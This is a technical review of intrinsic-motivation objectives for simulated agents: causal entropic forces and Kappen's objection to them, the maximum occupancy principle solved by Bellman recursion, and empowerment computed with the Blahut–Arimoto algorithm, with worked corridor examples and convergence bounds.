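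Reinhardt and colleagues tackled a harder problem: estimating the mutual information between an input signal and an output signal that both vary over time, as when a bacterium senses a changing concentration of food. This requires the overall probability of each output path, which is an average over many possible inputs. The simplest way to estimate that average gets exponentially harder as paths lengthen. They give two more efficient methods, one based on techniques for simulating polymers and the other on techniques for computing free energy, and applied their approach to a model of bacterial sensing with 182 coupled reactions. An agent in a Markov world doesn't need this average if every variable is recorded, because it can compute the probability of a path directly. If some variables are missing from the record, it needs to average again, because many hidden histories could have produced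 the same recorded path.

### The four experiments

Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the force to four simulated systems. In the simplest, it pushed a particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box. They explained that the centre is the point farthest from the walls, so random motion from there can take the greatest variety of paths.

In the second system, a pole hung from a cart, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. The paper suggests that the cart needs less energy to swing the pole to any other angle when the pole starts upright. A pole whirling in circles would also pass through every angle, but it would have a narrower range of angular momenta because it would keep turning in one direction.

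The other two systems imitate tests of animal intelligence. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc stands for the animal. One small disc lies outside a tube and another lies inside, where the large disc can't reach it. The force acted on the large disc, which knocked the outer small disc into the tube. That disc hit the one inside and released it, and the large disc then pushed the freed disc around.

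In the cooperation puzzle, two discs sit in separate compartments, and a separate force acts on each. Each compartment contains a light handle attached to one end of a string, and the string runs round a bar that carries a third disc. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling both ends at the same time moves the bar much more strongly than pulling one end, and they placed the two discs so that they had to coordinate their timing. The two discs lined up, pushed down on the handles together and brought the third disc within reach.

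Interesting behaviour appeared in all four systems only when the energy scale of the force, $k_BT_c$, exceeded the energy scale of the system's own motion and the horizon exceeded the time scale of that motion. For the cart and pole, the energy scale of the motion is the energy needed to lift the pole, and the time scale is the time the pole takes to swing through a half circle under gravity.

The article shows each result as a sequence of pictures and a film, without a success rate in the text. The only movable objects in the scene besides the large disc are the tool and the target, so it's hard to tell an affinity for tools from a tendency to hit whatever can move. The behaviour is still striking, because the same formula drives all four systems and contains no term for an upright pole or a freed disc. Wissner-Gross told Inside Science, a news service, that the program "does not require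 the explicit specification of a goal".

### Kappen's objection

Two published comments followed within the year. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, mostly claimed priority based on a simpler thermodynamic model from a decade earlier. He also called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, made a much more serious objection, which is that the exact force in these examples is zero. Path entropy in a Markov world is a sum of one entropy per step, as it is in the corridor. Suppose that at each step the system moves by some amount that depends on its state and then receives Gaussian noise. The first part moves the centre of the Gaussian, but entropy depends only on its width. For a single variable with noise variance $\nu$, each step contributes

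$$s_t=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\nu)$$

If $\nu$ is the same in every state, so is this number. With unit variance it is 1.42 nats, and 100 steps give 142 nats whether the pole starts upright, hanging or spinning. The path entropy then has no gradient, so there is no force. Wissner-Gross and Freer list three cases where their force vanishes: the dynamics are the same everywhere, the horizon shrinks to zero, or nothing is random. Kappen's argument adds a fourth case, where the noise has constant size, as Wissner-Gross and Freer assume.

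Equation 11 leads to the same conclusion. If the record shows the system's full state, one can work out every push from the path, so the path is exactly as probable as the pushes that made it:

$$-\ln\Pr = \text{constant}+\sum_n \frac{f_n^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a push. A push of +1 and a push of −1 have the same square, so they are equally surprising. Averaged over many futures, the left and right pushes cancel. Path weight sampling would therefore remove the error in the density estimate and the force along with it, and the cart would only jitter from sampling noise.

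The corridor's path entropy was likewise the same in every cell once its paths included the actions. Kappen's result requires that different pushes always produce different trajectories and that the range of possible pushes is the same in every state. For example, agents built on the maximum occupancy principle can have fewer actions available beside a wall, so his objection doesn't apply to them.

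Kappen also considers what happens if the time steps become infinitely short. The entropy per step becomes $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\nu\,dt)$, which goes to minus infinity as $dt$ shrinks, while the number of steps goes to infinity. Path entropy then has no finite value. One can replace it with relative entropy, which measures how far the distribution over paths departs from that of some reference system:

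$$K(x_0)=\tfrac12\Big\langle\int_0^T u(t,x_t)^{\top}\nu^{-1}u(t,x_t)\,dt\Big\rangle$$

Here $u$ is the difference between the two systems' drifts. This quantity does depend on the starting state, so its gradient could be the reported force. But it requires choosing a reference system, and Kappen points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. In any case, their derivation uses a finite interval $\epsilon$, so the discrete argument is the one that applies.

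They don't appear to have published a reply. The films could be accurate even if the objection is right. But if the simulated cart did swing up its pole, the force must have come from the walls, an incomplete record of the paths, or the way the program estimated their probabilities, because the exact path entropy of a fully recorded Markov system with constant noise couldn't have produced it.

### Walls

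Kappen accepts that path entropy could depend on position if the walls absorb whatever hits them, in which case the reported behaviour would come entirely from the walls. But he writes that all the examples explicitly use elastic collisions, and argues that these leave the entropy unchanged because a path that bounces is the mirror image of one that doesn't. The main text of Wissner-Gross and Freer doesn't describe the collisions as elastic, so he is presumably referring to the supplement. The derivation in the main text assigns zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, which sounds more like absorption.

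The calculations in the rest of this passage on walls appear in neither paper. They show that the answer depends on what happens at the wall and on what the program records.

Take an elastic wall and a program that records only positions. A particle that starts at the wall and receives a Gaussian displacement can end up only on one side. The wall folds the left half of the Gaussian onto the right half, which doubles the density there:

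$$h_{\text{wall}}=-\int_0^\infty 2\varphi(x)\ln\big(2\varphi(x)\big)\,dx=h_{\text{open}}-\ln 2$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the Gaussian and $h_{\text{open}}$ is its entropy in open space. The loss of $\ln 2=0.69$ nats is one bit, because we can no longer tell from the final position whether the particle bounced. The loss falls to 0.36 nats for a particle that starts one standard deviation from the wall and to 0.06 nats at two. This produces a force towards the centre of the box, which Kappen's mirror-image argument does not account for.

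Suppose the program now records momentum as well as position. A particle starts 1 unit from the wall, receives a random velocity and then moves freely for one unit of time. It ends at position 2 if its velocity is 1 away from the wall, or if its velocity is 3 towards the wall and it bounces. Its final speed is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the two count as different outcomes and no entropy is lost. In general, two such speeds that lead to the same position differ by twice the starting distance from the wall, so they are equal only if the particle starts exactly at the wall.

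Wissner-Gross and Freer define a path by both position and momentum, so under their definition an elastic wall should exert no entropic force, as Kappen says. A density estimate could produce one by accident. Very close to the wall, two outcomes that the definition treats as distinct have speeds that differ by less than the estimate's smoothing width, so the program would merge them.

The zero-probability rule allows two further readings. The first is to delete the paths that leave and rescale the others so that their probabilities add up to one. At the wall this leaves half a Gaussian, whose entropy is again $\ln 2$ lower than in open space, so the particle moves to the centre. The second is to delete the paths without rescaling. Half the probability is then missing at the wall, and the result depends on the unit of length. With a noise width of 1 millimetre, the one-step entropy in millimetres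 is 1.42 in the open and half of that, 0.71, at the wall, which pushes the particle away from the wall. In metres the entropies are −5.49 and −2.74, which pulls the particle towards it. A physical force can't depend on the choice of unit, so this reading can't be the intended one. It is also the reading in which the total probability changes with the starting position, so the term that the derivation drops would not be zero.

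| Treatment of the wall | One-step entropy of a particle near the wall |
|---|---|
| Elastic, position and momentum recorded | Same as in the open |
| Elastic, only position recorded | Lower, by up to 0.69 nats |
| Leaving paths deleted, others rescaled | Lower, by up to 0.69 nats |
| Leaving paths deleted, others not rescaled | Higher or lower, depending on the unit of length |

The box experiment therefore has at least two possible explanations, although neither fits both a literal reading of the definition and elastic walls. Walls explain less about the cart and pole, because the program has to rank one angle above another and no wall limits the angle.

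### Incomplete records of the path

Kappen mentions a second possible explanation: if the program doesn't record every variable, the recorded variables no longer form a first-order Markov process, and path entropy doesn't reduce to a sum of constants. He thinks this might explain the tool-use and cooperation puzzles but not the box or the pole, and he notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer never describe incomplete observation as necessary. They measure path diversity "over all degrees of freedom of the system", which seems to rule out incomplete observation.

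An estimator can leave information out even when the definition doesn't. The easiest way to simplify a path is to keep only its last point, and a small calculation (again not in either paper) suggests why this would favour an upright pole. Suppose a deviation from balance grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, roughly as it does near the top, or shrinks by a factor of 0.8, as it does near the bottom if there is friction. Add unit-variance noise at each step. After ten steps, the entropies in nats are:

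| | Whole path | Final state only |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations grow (upright) | 14.19 | 3.64 |
| Deviations shrink (hanging) | 14.19 | 1.92 |

The entropy of the whole path is the same in both cases, as Kappen's argument implies. But the final states spread much more widely near the top, because the motion amplifies early noise. A program that estimates the density of final states would therefore favour keeping the pole up. Whether the original program did this depends on the calculation in the supplement.

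Independent implementations of the force simplify the path in several ways. A programmer called dyth published an attempted reimplementation of Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle in a box, based on the article and its supplement. The program generates random walks (200 in the example settings) and applies kernel density estimation to their end states. According to its description, the code "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably" and the computed direction is the opposite of the expected one. The program moves the particle towards the most likely end state, whereas Equation 11 gives the greatest weight to unlikely paths, so the error may be a reversed sign.

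*Notes On Entropic Forcing*, a web page about a third party's Python program for the same task, reports a better result. This program also estimates the density of end states, but it multiplies each first action by the negative of the density, and the particle settles near the centre of the box. This is expected from end states alone, because random walks that start near a wall pile up against it. The program uses the density rather than its logarithm as the weight, so it succeeds with a rule related to equation 11, not with equation 11 itself. The two accounts may also describe the same code, in which case they are not separate tests.

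Hornischer and colleagues use the size of a path in place of its probability. They take the squared radius of gyration, which is the average squared distance of the path's points from their common centre:

$$R^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mathbf r_k-\bar{\mathbf r})^2$$

and weight each first push by the logarithm of $R^2$ relative to its average. Size and probability can be very different. In a random walk on a line, ten unit steps to the right are exactly as probable as ten steps that alternate right and left, but the first path has an $R^2$ of 10 and the second has 0.25. The resulting force moves an agent in directions where its imagined paths can spread out, and away from directions where they would collide with a neighbour. With 800 agents, the arrangement changed as the imagined paths grew longer. The agents were scattered at random when the paths were about as long as an agent is wide.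 They formed short chains at 3.2 widths, a labyrinth at 5.6 and a pattern of closed cells at 10.8. These simulations show that the sampled force can organise a crowd, but they include none of the four tasks from 2013.

In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), the agents' record is incomplete by design, because each one senses the others only as a projection onto a ring of sensors around its body. For every action it might take, an agent computes the entropy of the visual states that could follow, assuming the others continue in straight lines. Groups of these agents moved in dense, orderly formations like flocks of birds, or turned as they travelled, more like fish or insects. Kappen's objection doesn't apply to this model, because many different arrangements of the group can produce the same view.

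A program by Fishberg, Wong and Huver, in *AutonomousAgents*, is further from the original. At each junction in a maze, it simulates random moves after a left turn and after a right turn, and takes the turn that leads to more acceptable outcomes. It counts surviving futures and doesn't estimate the probability of any path. The same rule plays draughts badly because a win ends the game and leaves no further moves to count, so neither side tries to win. According to the program's description, "entropy" would have to include a positive value for winning, which means the designer has to add the goal after all.

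*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to confirming the pole result, but it uses a different quantity, a "kicked" version of the causal entropic force. The agent chooses a single push, and the score is the most information that this push could carry into the trajectory that follows. Random variation that the agent doesn't control no longer raises the score, so the measure is a form of empowerment. The paper computes it from a linear approximation to the dynamics, without sampling any paths. With a horizon of half a second and a torque of at most 1 newton-metre, a simulated pendulum swung up in about ten seconds and stayed upright.

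The preference for the upright position in this version also depends on observation noise. If the agent could observe each state exactly, the first state after the push would already contain everything the trajectory could reveal about the push, and the pendulum's score would be the same everywhere. Tiomkin and colleagues add noise to the observations and note that it is essential for comparing states. Near the top, the unstable motion magnifies a small push until it stands out from that noise.

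## Computing path entropy with a recursion over states

An agent that knows the transition probabilities of its world can compute path entropy without sampling trajectories. In a Markov world, path entropy is the sum of one entropy per step, so the value of a state is the entropy of the next step plus the expected value of the next state. This is a Bellman equation, which a program can solve by repeatedly updating a table with one entry per state. The table for the corridor has five entries however far ahead the agent looks, while the number of paths grows almost threefold with each step.

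Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use this recursion for their maximum occupancy principle, which holds that an agent should spread itself as widely as possible over future paths of actions and states. They set no final step, so the total entropy would usually be infinite. To keep it finite, they multiply the entropy of each later step by another factor of $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to each path having probability $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step. The average path would then last $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps if $\gamma=0.99$.

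### The objective and its solution

The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

The first entropy measures how unpredictably the agent picks its action, and the second how unpredictably the world responds. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ except when studying noise or another creature's movements, so most of the behaviour they report comes from the entropy of actions alone.

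They also argue that entropy is the only suitable measure of occupancy. Suppose an agent gains $C(p)$ from taking a step of probability $p$. If rarer steps bring larger gains, $C$ is smooth, and the expected gain of a two-step path is the sum of the expected gains of its steps, then $C(p)$ must be $-k\ln p$ for some positive constant $k$, and the average gain is entropy.

Mutual information doesn't add up across steps in this way, as their counterexample shows. An agent takes its only available action and lands in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. In room 1 it picks one of two actions at random, and in room 2 it always takes a third. The information between the full action sequence and the path is one bit more than the sum over the separate steps, because the second action reveals which room the agent landed in. The per-step sum leaves this bit out. If the policy depends only on the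 current state, that sum is the directed information from the discussion of feedback. Open-loop empowerment has no such recursion.

For path entropy, the best policy and its value are

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')}{\alpha}\right),\qquad V^*(s)=\alpha\ln Z(s)$$

where $Z(s)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all available actions. The agent favours actions that lead to valuable states, but every available action keeps some probability.

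To solve the equations, one guesses a value for every state, computes $\alpha\ln Z(s)$ from the guesses, and repeats with the results. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this converges to the same solution from any starting guess. The influence of the starting guess shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per iteration, so with $\gamma=0.99$ a thousandfold reduction takes about 690 iterations. They stopped when no value changed by more than 0.001, which for $\gamma=0.99$ leaves an error of at most 0.1 nats.

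### Two iterations on the corridor

In their grid worlds an agent can't choose to walk into a wall. Applied to the corridor, this rule leaves two actions at each end and three in every other cell. The world is deterministic, so with $\alpha=1$ the update is

$$V(s)\leftarrow\ln\sum_{s'}e^{\gamma V(s')}$$

where the sum runs over the cells the agent can move to, including its own. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a starting guess of zero, the values in nats are:

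| Cell | After 1 iteration | After 2 iterations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 (end) | 0.69 | 1.52 | 9.57 |
| 2 or 4 | 1.10 | 1.98 | 10.10 |
| 3 (centre) | 1.10 | 2.09 | 10.23 |

The first iteration only counts available actions, which gives $\ln 2$ at the ends and $\ln 3$ elsewhere. In the second, cell 1 gets $\ln(e^{0.9\times0.69}+e^{0.9\times1.10})=\ln(1.87+2.69)=1.52$, and cell 2 gets a lower value than cell 3 because it borders an end. The values are still far below their limits, but the difference between centre and end is already 0.57 nats, close to its final 0.65. The policy depends only on differences between values, so it becomes usable long before the values converge.

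At the limit, an agent in the centre stays there with probability 0.36 and moves to each side with probability 0.32. Over a long run it spends 32% of its time in the centre and 9% at each end.

As before, the preference for the centre disappears if the agent can also push against the walls, because every cell is then worth $\ln 3/(1-0.9)=10.99$ nats. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent nine actions in every living state in one of their own worlds, and its behaviour also changed.

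### Rooms, a predator and a pole

That world has four rooms of five by five cells, joined by narrow openings, with food in one corner of each room. The agent can move in eight directions or stay put. Each step uses one unit of energy, food restores some, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. With 104 cells and 101 energy levels, the table has 10,504 entries.

The occupancy agent stored energy and then travelled through all four rooms. Unless the food restored very little, it visited every cell during an episode of 50,000 steps. When its energy was low, it walked straight to food with hardly any variation. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with an agent that earned a reward for each step it stayed alive, plus a tiny bonus for food. They made the rewarded agent act at random 45% of the time so that it survived about as long as the occupancy agent. The rewarded agent still spent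 most of its time around one food source.

In a second world, the agent is a mouse with a home that a cat can't enter, and the only food lies outside. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and ran to the unguarded food. It circled clockwise and anticlockwise almost equally often, while a rewarded mouse with the same average lifetime went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits.

The third system is a cart with a pole, but the task is not the swing-up that Wissner-Gross and Freer reported for their sampled force. The pole starts already raised, and the agent dies if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, which the paper calls dancing. An agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright, the position farthest from death. Both agents had reason to keep the pole from falling, but the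 occupancy agent also gained entropy from every safe variation in its pushes.

The weight $\beta$ matters when the environment includes randomness. In a fourth experiment, a pet wandered at random on one side of a fence that the agent could open or close. The fence was open about half the time with $\beta=0$ and almost always with $\beta=1$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe opening the fence as a basic form of altruism. But the formula would reward the agent equally for releasing a ball that rolled at random, so the result shows a preference for unpredictability in whatever the state includes.

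A later paper, *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, reports agents that are drawn to objects they can play with and that use objects as tools to reach more space.

### Why the agent avoids death

A dead agent in these worlds has one action, which leaves it dead. Its entropy per step is zero, so the recursion becomes $V=\gamma V$, whose only solution is $V=0$. Living states with a choice of actions have positive values, so maximizing path entropy favours survival without a separate penalty for dying.

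The strength of the aversion depends on the horizon. With $\alpha=1$, the agent is $e^{\gamma V}$ times as likely to take a safe action leading to a state of value $V$ as to take a fatal one. For a value of 10 nats and $\gamma=0.9$, as in the corridor, the ratio is about 8,100. With $\gamma=0.99$, the values are roughly ten times larger, and the agent would almost never take an action it knew to be fatal.

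Food matters to the agent only because it postpones death. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent a larger energy store, it ate less often. With a small store, it had to eat frequently, at a rate similar to that of an agent rewarded for food.

All of this depends on the dead agent having fewer actions than the living one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show this with a score that ignores the number of actions and measures only how far the policy departs from a uniform choice among them. A dead agent with one action then scores as well as a living agent choosing evenly among nine, so the best policy is a random walk and the agent soon starves. The original objective would have the same result if the dead agent were given nine actions that had no effect, whereas those actions would add nothing to empowerment.

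Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compare this treatment of death with active inference, a theory in which agents seek preferred states and try to resolve uncertainty about what they can't observe. Their active inference agent needs an explicit cost for death. With a cost of zero, it preferred near-starvation to a full energy store unless its policy was close to deterministic. A cost of about 1,382, which was consistent with the preferences they had given the agent, made it long-lived but reluctant to explore. They settled on 100. The occupancy agent needs no such number, but its designer still decides which actions remain after death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report that *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* argues that the two theories differ mainly in whether the constraint that keeps the agent alive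 is explicit or implicit.

### The comparison with five-step empowerment

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also placed an empowerment agent in the four rooms. It computed five-step empowerment for each state it could enter next and moved to the state with the highest value, breaking ties at random. Five steps were enough to reach into a neighbouring room, and with nine actions there are 59,049 five-step sequences per state. The agent shuttled between the middle of a room and its food. On the cart, an empowerment agent kept the pole nearly upright.

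Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, concluded that empowerment tends to collapse into nearly deterministic behaviour. Their support for this is weaker than for their similar claim about active inference. They say that the collapse can be proved for specific versions of the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, but for empowerment they report only what happened in the grid world and the cart-pole.

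Those experiments changed the objective, the horizon and the action rule at once, but the corridor is small enough to separate their effects. We can give every agent the same available moves and compare the greedy rule with a soft rule that picks each reachable cell with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Scores are in nats, and the occupancy agent's score is $\gamma V$.

| Score and action rule | From cell 2: left, stay, right | Long-run time in cell 3 |
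|---|---|---|
| Maximum occupancy, soft | 0.23, 0.36, 0.41 | 32% |
| Maximum occupancy, greedy | 0, 0, 1 | 100% |
| Two-step empowerment, soft | 0.25, 0.33, 0.42 | 32% |
| Two-step empowerment, greedy | 0, 0, 1 | 100% |
| Four-step empowerment, greedy with random ties | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 23% |

With the same action rule, the two objectives produce almost the same behaviour here. A longer horizon also stops the greedy empowerment agent from settling, but only because every cell then has the same empowerment. Maximum occupancy gives a reason for the soft rule, since its values include entropy that a greedy agent would never collect. With empowerment, the researcher chooses the action rule separately.

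The corridor has no food and no death, so it can't settle what happened in the four rooms. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote provide some further evidence from a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, where food comes and goes and the agent must visit a source to check it. The occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, while a five-step empowerment agent stayed around one of them. The other source was eight moves away, beyond the empowerment agent's horizon, whereas the occupancy agent's effective horizon was about 100 steps. They mention a ten-step version whose horizon would have covered both corners, but didn't run it because, with five actions, it would have required 9.8 million sequences per state instead of 3,125.

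They also write that the empowerment policy is deterministic by definition. This confuses the probing distribution, which is usually random, with the greedy behaviour policy, which makes the agent predictable.

Neither study tried a soft rule for empowerment, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied the softness of their active inference agent. At the softest settings it visited both food sources in 80–85% of episodes, and at the hardest it almost never left the first one it reached. So an agent can appear to settle because of its action rule. But softness didn't explain all of the difference between the active inference and occupancy agents. When they matched the two as closely as they could for lifespan and randomness of action, the active inference agent made 3.8 trips per thousand steps and the occupancy agent made 13.3.

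Noise affects occupancy and empowerment differently, whatever the rule or horizon. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that the agent jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. Its choices in that room have no effect on where it goes, so they add nothing to its empowerment. Under maximum occupancy, the agent is still rewarded for the full entropy of its actions there, and when $\beta>0$ it is also rewarded for the entropy of the random jumps. The agent spent more time in the room as $\beta$ rose. It spent less time there as $\gamma$ rose, because a far-sighted agent takes into account that it can't reliably reach food from the room.

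Estimation error also affected the comparison, in the opposite direction to the one the authors stress. On the cart, they estimated three-step empowerment from 300 random samples, holding each action for ten time steps. They attribute all the remaining randomness in the empowerment agent's movements to this approximation, and expect a more precise estimate to make the agent even more predictable.

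### When the table is too large

The computation the recursion needs depends on the number of states, which multiplies with every variable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues divided each of the cart and pole's four continuous variables into 31 grid points and interpolated linearly between them. This gave about 1.8 million entries, once they included whether the agent was alive. The convergence proof covers finite tables, so it doesn't establish how close the interpolated values are to those of the continuous system. Refining the grid is one way to check. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote stored their agent's continuous belief about each food source in steps of 0.1, and steps of 0.01 gave nearly the same values in the three states they plotted.

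In their last experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot whose body alone has 27 observed variables, too many for a grid. They used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains neural networks to approximate the values and the policy. It already includes a bonus for action entropy, so they only had to set the reward to zero. After up to three million training steps, the robot could stay on its feet, walk, jump and spin. It ranged much farther than a robot that was rewarded for survival and had a matched average lifetime. When they added an energy limit and a food source, it went to the food first and wandered afterwards.

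Here the agent follows what the networks have learned, which may differ from the optimal policy and vary between training runs. For example, one of the five rewarded robots often failed to find the food and was left out of the analysis.

Continuous actions also weaken the argument that survival follows from the definition, because differential entropy, unlike discrete entropy, can be negative. Each of the robot's eight motors takes a command between −1 and 1, so a uniformly random policy has an entropy of $8\ln 2=5.5$ nats per step. If the designer rescaled the same commands to run from −0.4 to 0.4, the maximum would be $8\ln 0.8=-1.8$ nats. Every step alive would then lower the score, and the best policy would be to fall over at once, since death scores zero. Even on the original scale, a command chosen with a standard deviation below about 0.24 has negative entropy, so a stretch of walking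 that needs precise control of every motor also lowers the score.

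## Computing empowerment exactly with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Open-loop empowerment has no recursion like the one for path entropy, so an exact calculation has to handle each action sequence as a whole. For every state it scores, the program lists all the sequences, computes the distribution of outcomes for each, and uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the probing distribution that carries the most information. Arimoto and Blahut each published the algorithm in 1972 for communication channels, and it can find the capacity of any finite table of outcome probabilities to any desired accuracy.

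In a deterministic world, counting the reachable states gives the same answer as Blahut–Arimoto with less computation. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) counts states in a noise-free grid world and uses Blahut–Arimoto only in a version where the agent sometimes veers left or right of its intended direction.

### Reweighting the action sequences

Let $p(s\mid a)$ be the probability that action sequence $a$ ends in sensed state $s$. With $m$ sequences, the algorithm runs as follows.

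1. Give every sequence the same probability, $p(a)=1/m$.
2. Compute the average outcome distribution, $q(s)=\sum_a p(a)\,p(s\mid a)$.
3. For each sequence, compute how far its outcomes diverge from that average:

$$d(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\ln\frac{p(s\mid a)}{q(s)}$$

4. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $e^{d(a)}$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.
5. Go back to step 2.

The divergence $d(a)$ is zero if a sequence's outcome distribution matches the average, and large if the sequence leads somewhere the others seldom go. Step 4 therefore moves probability towards distinctive sequences. The estimate of empowerment in any round is $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$, the mutual information under the current probing distribution. This estimate never decreases between rounds. Salge and colleagues note that the algorithm can start from other distributions if every sequence has a nonzero probability,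 because the update multiplies each probability and a zero would stay zero.

The algorithm converges when every sequence still in use has the same divergence and no unused sequence has a larger one. That shared divergence is the capacity. Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues (2020) explain in *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* that this condition is necessary and sufficient, so any distribution that meets it is optimal.

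Jung and colleagues give an example that shows how much the reweighting can matter. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. Under uniform probing the agent almost always ends in state 1, so the mutual information is only 0.056 nats. Each common action has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.99)=0.01$, and the rare action has $\ln 100=4.6$. Multiplying each action's probability by the exponential of its divergence gives the common actions a combined weight of 1 and raises the rare action's weight from 0.01 to 1. After normalisation each outcome has probability one half, and the estimate is $\ln 2=0.693$ nats, the exact capacity.

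One round is enough in any deterministic world. In such a world, $d(a)$ is minus the logarithm of the total probability of the state that $a$ leads to. Step 4 therefore divides each sequence's probability by that total, which makes all reachable states equally likely. In the corridor, an end cell had a four-step score of 1.81 bits under uniform random actions. One round raises this to the correct 2.32 bits, which removes the greedy agent's mistaken incentive to walk to the middle.

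More than one probing distribution may achieve the capacity. Ji and colleagues prove the reachable-state formula by keeping only one sequence for each reachable state. Blahut–Arimoto starts from uniform probabilities, so it divides each state's probability among all the sequences that lead there, but it gives the same empowerment.

### Bounds on the capacity

With noise, the algorithm usually needs many rounds, and the user has to decide when to stop. Each round provides a lower and an upper bound on the capacity $C$ at no extra cost:

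$$\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)\;\le\; C\;\le\;\max_a d(a)$$

The lower bound follows from the definition of capacity. For the upper bound, take the divergences $d(a)$ from the current round and average them using the optimal probabilities $p^*(a)$. The result is

$$\sum_a p^*(a)\,d(a)=C+D(q^*\,\|\,q)$$

where $q^*$ is the optimal average outcome and $D$ is its divergence from the current one. Since $D$ can't be negative, this average is at least $C$. The largest divergence is at least as big as any average of divergences, so it is at least $C$ too.

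As an example, we add noise to the corridor and place the agent in cell 1, at one end. "Left" and "stay" keep it in cell 1, while "right" moves it to cell 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it there. The one-step capacity is 0.4285 nats.

| Rounds completed | Probability of "right" | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.4131 | 0.6190 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.4272 | 0.4794 |
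| 2 | 0.426 | 0.4284 | 0.4435 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.4285 | 0.4331 |

Yu (2009), in *Squeezing the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm for faster convergence*, stops the algorithm when the gap between the two bounds is smaller than the error the user will accept. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, use a closely related test, stopping when no input's probability has grown by more than a set factor in the latest round. Both tests guarantee the accuracy of the result, but they can overstate the remaining error. After three rounds in the corridor example, the gap is 0.0046 nats although the lower bound is already correct to four decimals.

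Jung and colleagues instead stopped when the estimate changed by less than 0.00001 between rounds, or after 150 rounds. But the estimate can change this slowly while it is still far from the true value. For example, an agent with three actions has 59,049 ten-step sequences. Suppose one of them leaves a faulty lamp on with probability 3/4, while all the others leave it on with probability 1/4. The capacity is 0.131 nats. Uniform probing almost never tries the special sequence, so the estimate starts at 0.000009 nats and rises to 0.000016 after one round. The change is below the threshold, so the program stops and returns an empowerment of almost zero. The upper bound at that point is 0.55 nats, so a program that checked it would have continued. About 25 rounds would have brought the estimate within 5% of the capacity.

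This failure happens only with a long list of sequences. With 243 sequences, the first change in the lamp example would be 0.0016 nats, and the program would continue. The cap of 150 rounds is also fairly safe at that length. Nakagawa and colleagues quote Arimoto's result that, for $m$ sequences and a uniform start, the error after $N$ rounds is at most $\ln(m)/N$. With 243 sequences and 150 rounds, that bound is 0.037 nats.

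A greedy agent only needs to know which neighbouring state has the highest empowerment, so further rounds can't change its choice once the lower bound for one state exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. If two states' intervals still overlap, the difference between their estimates may come from stopping early.

### Slow convergence and estimated tables

Convergence tends to be slow when different sequences have similar outcome distributions. Yu proves that, near the solution, the share of outcome probability common to all inputs sets a lower limit on the fraction of the error that remains after each round. On 100 random channels with two inputs and eight outputs, the original algorithm sometimes took hundreds of rounds. When Yu multiplied the divergences by a suitable constant before taking exponentials, no channel needed more than 40 rounds. A more elaborate version never needed more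 than 16.

Nakagawa and colleagues found that convergence is also slow when an optimal probing distribution gives an action zero probability even though that action's divergence equals the capacity. The algorithm then takes a very long time to remove the action, because its divergence barely differs from those of the actions worth keeping. After $N$ iterations, the error in the action's probability shrinks only in proportion to $1/N$, although the error in the capacity estimate can shrink in proportion to $1/N^2$.

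In general, the probing distribution is harder to compute than the capacity. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) proves that no general stopping rule can guarantee that the current distribution is within a chosen distance of an optimal one. This is harmless for a greedy agent, which uses only the capacity, but it matters for a researcher who wants to interpret the distribution as a list of the agent's most useful actions.

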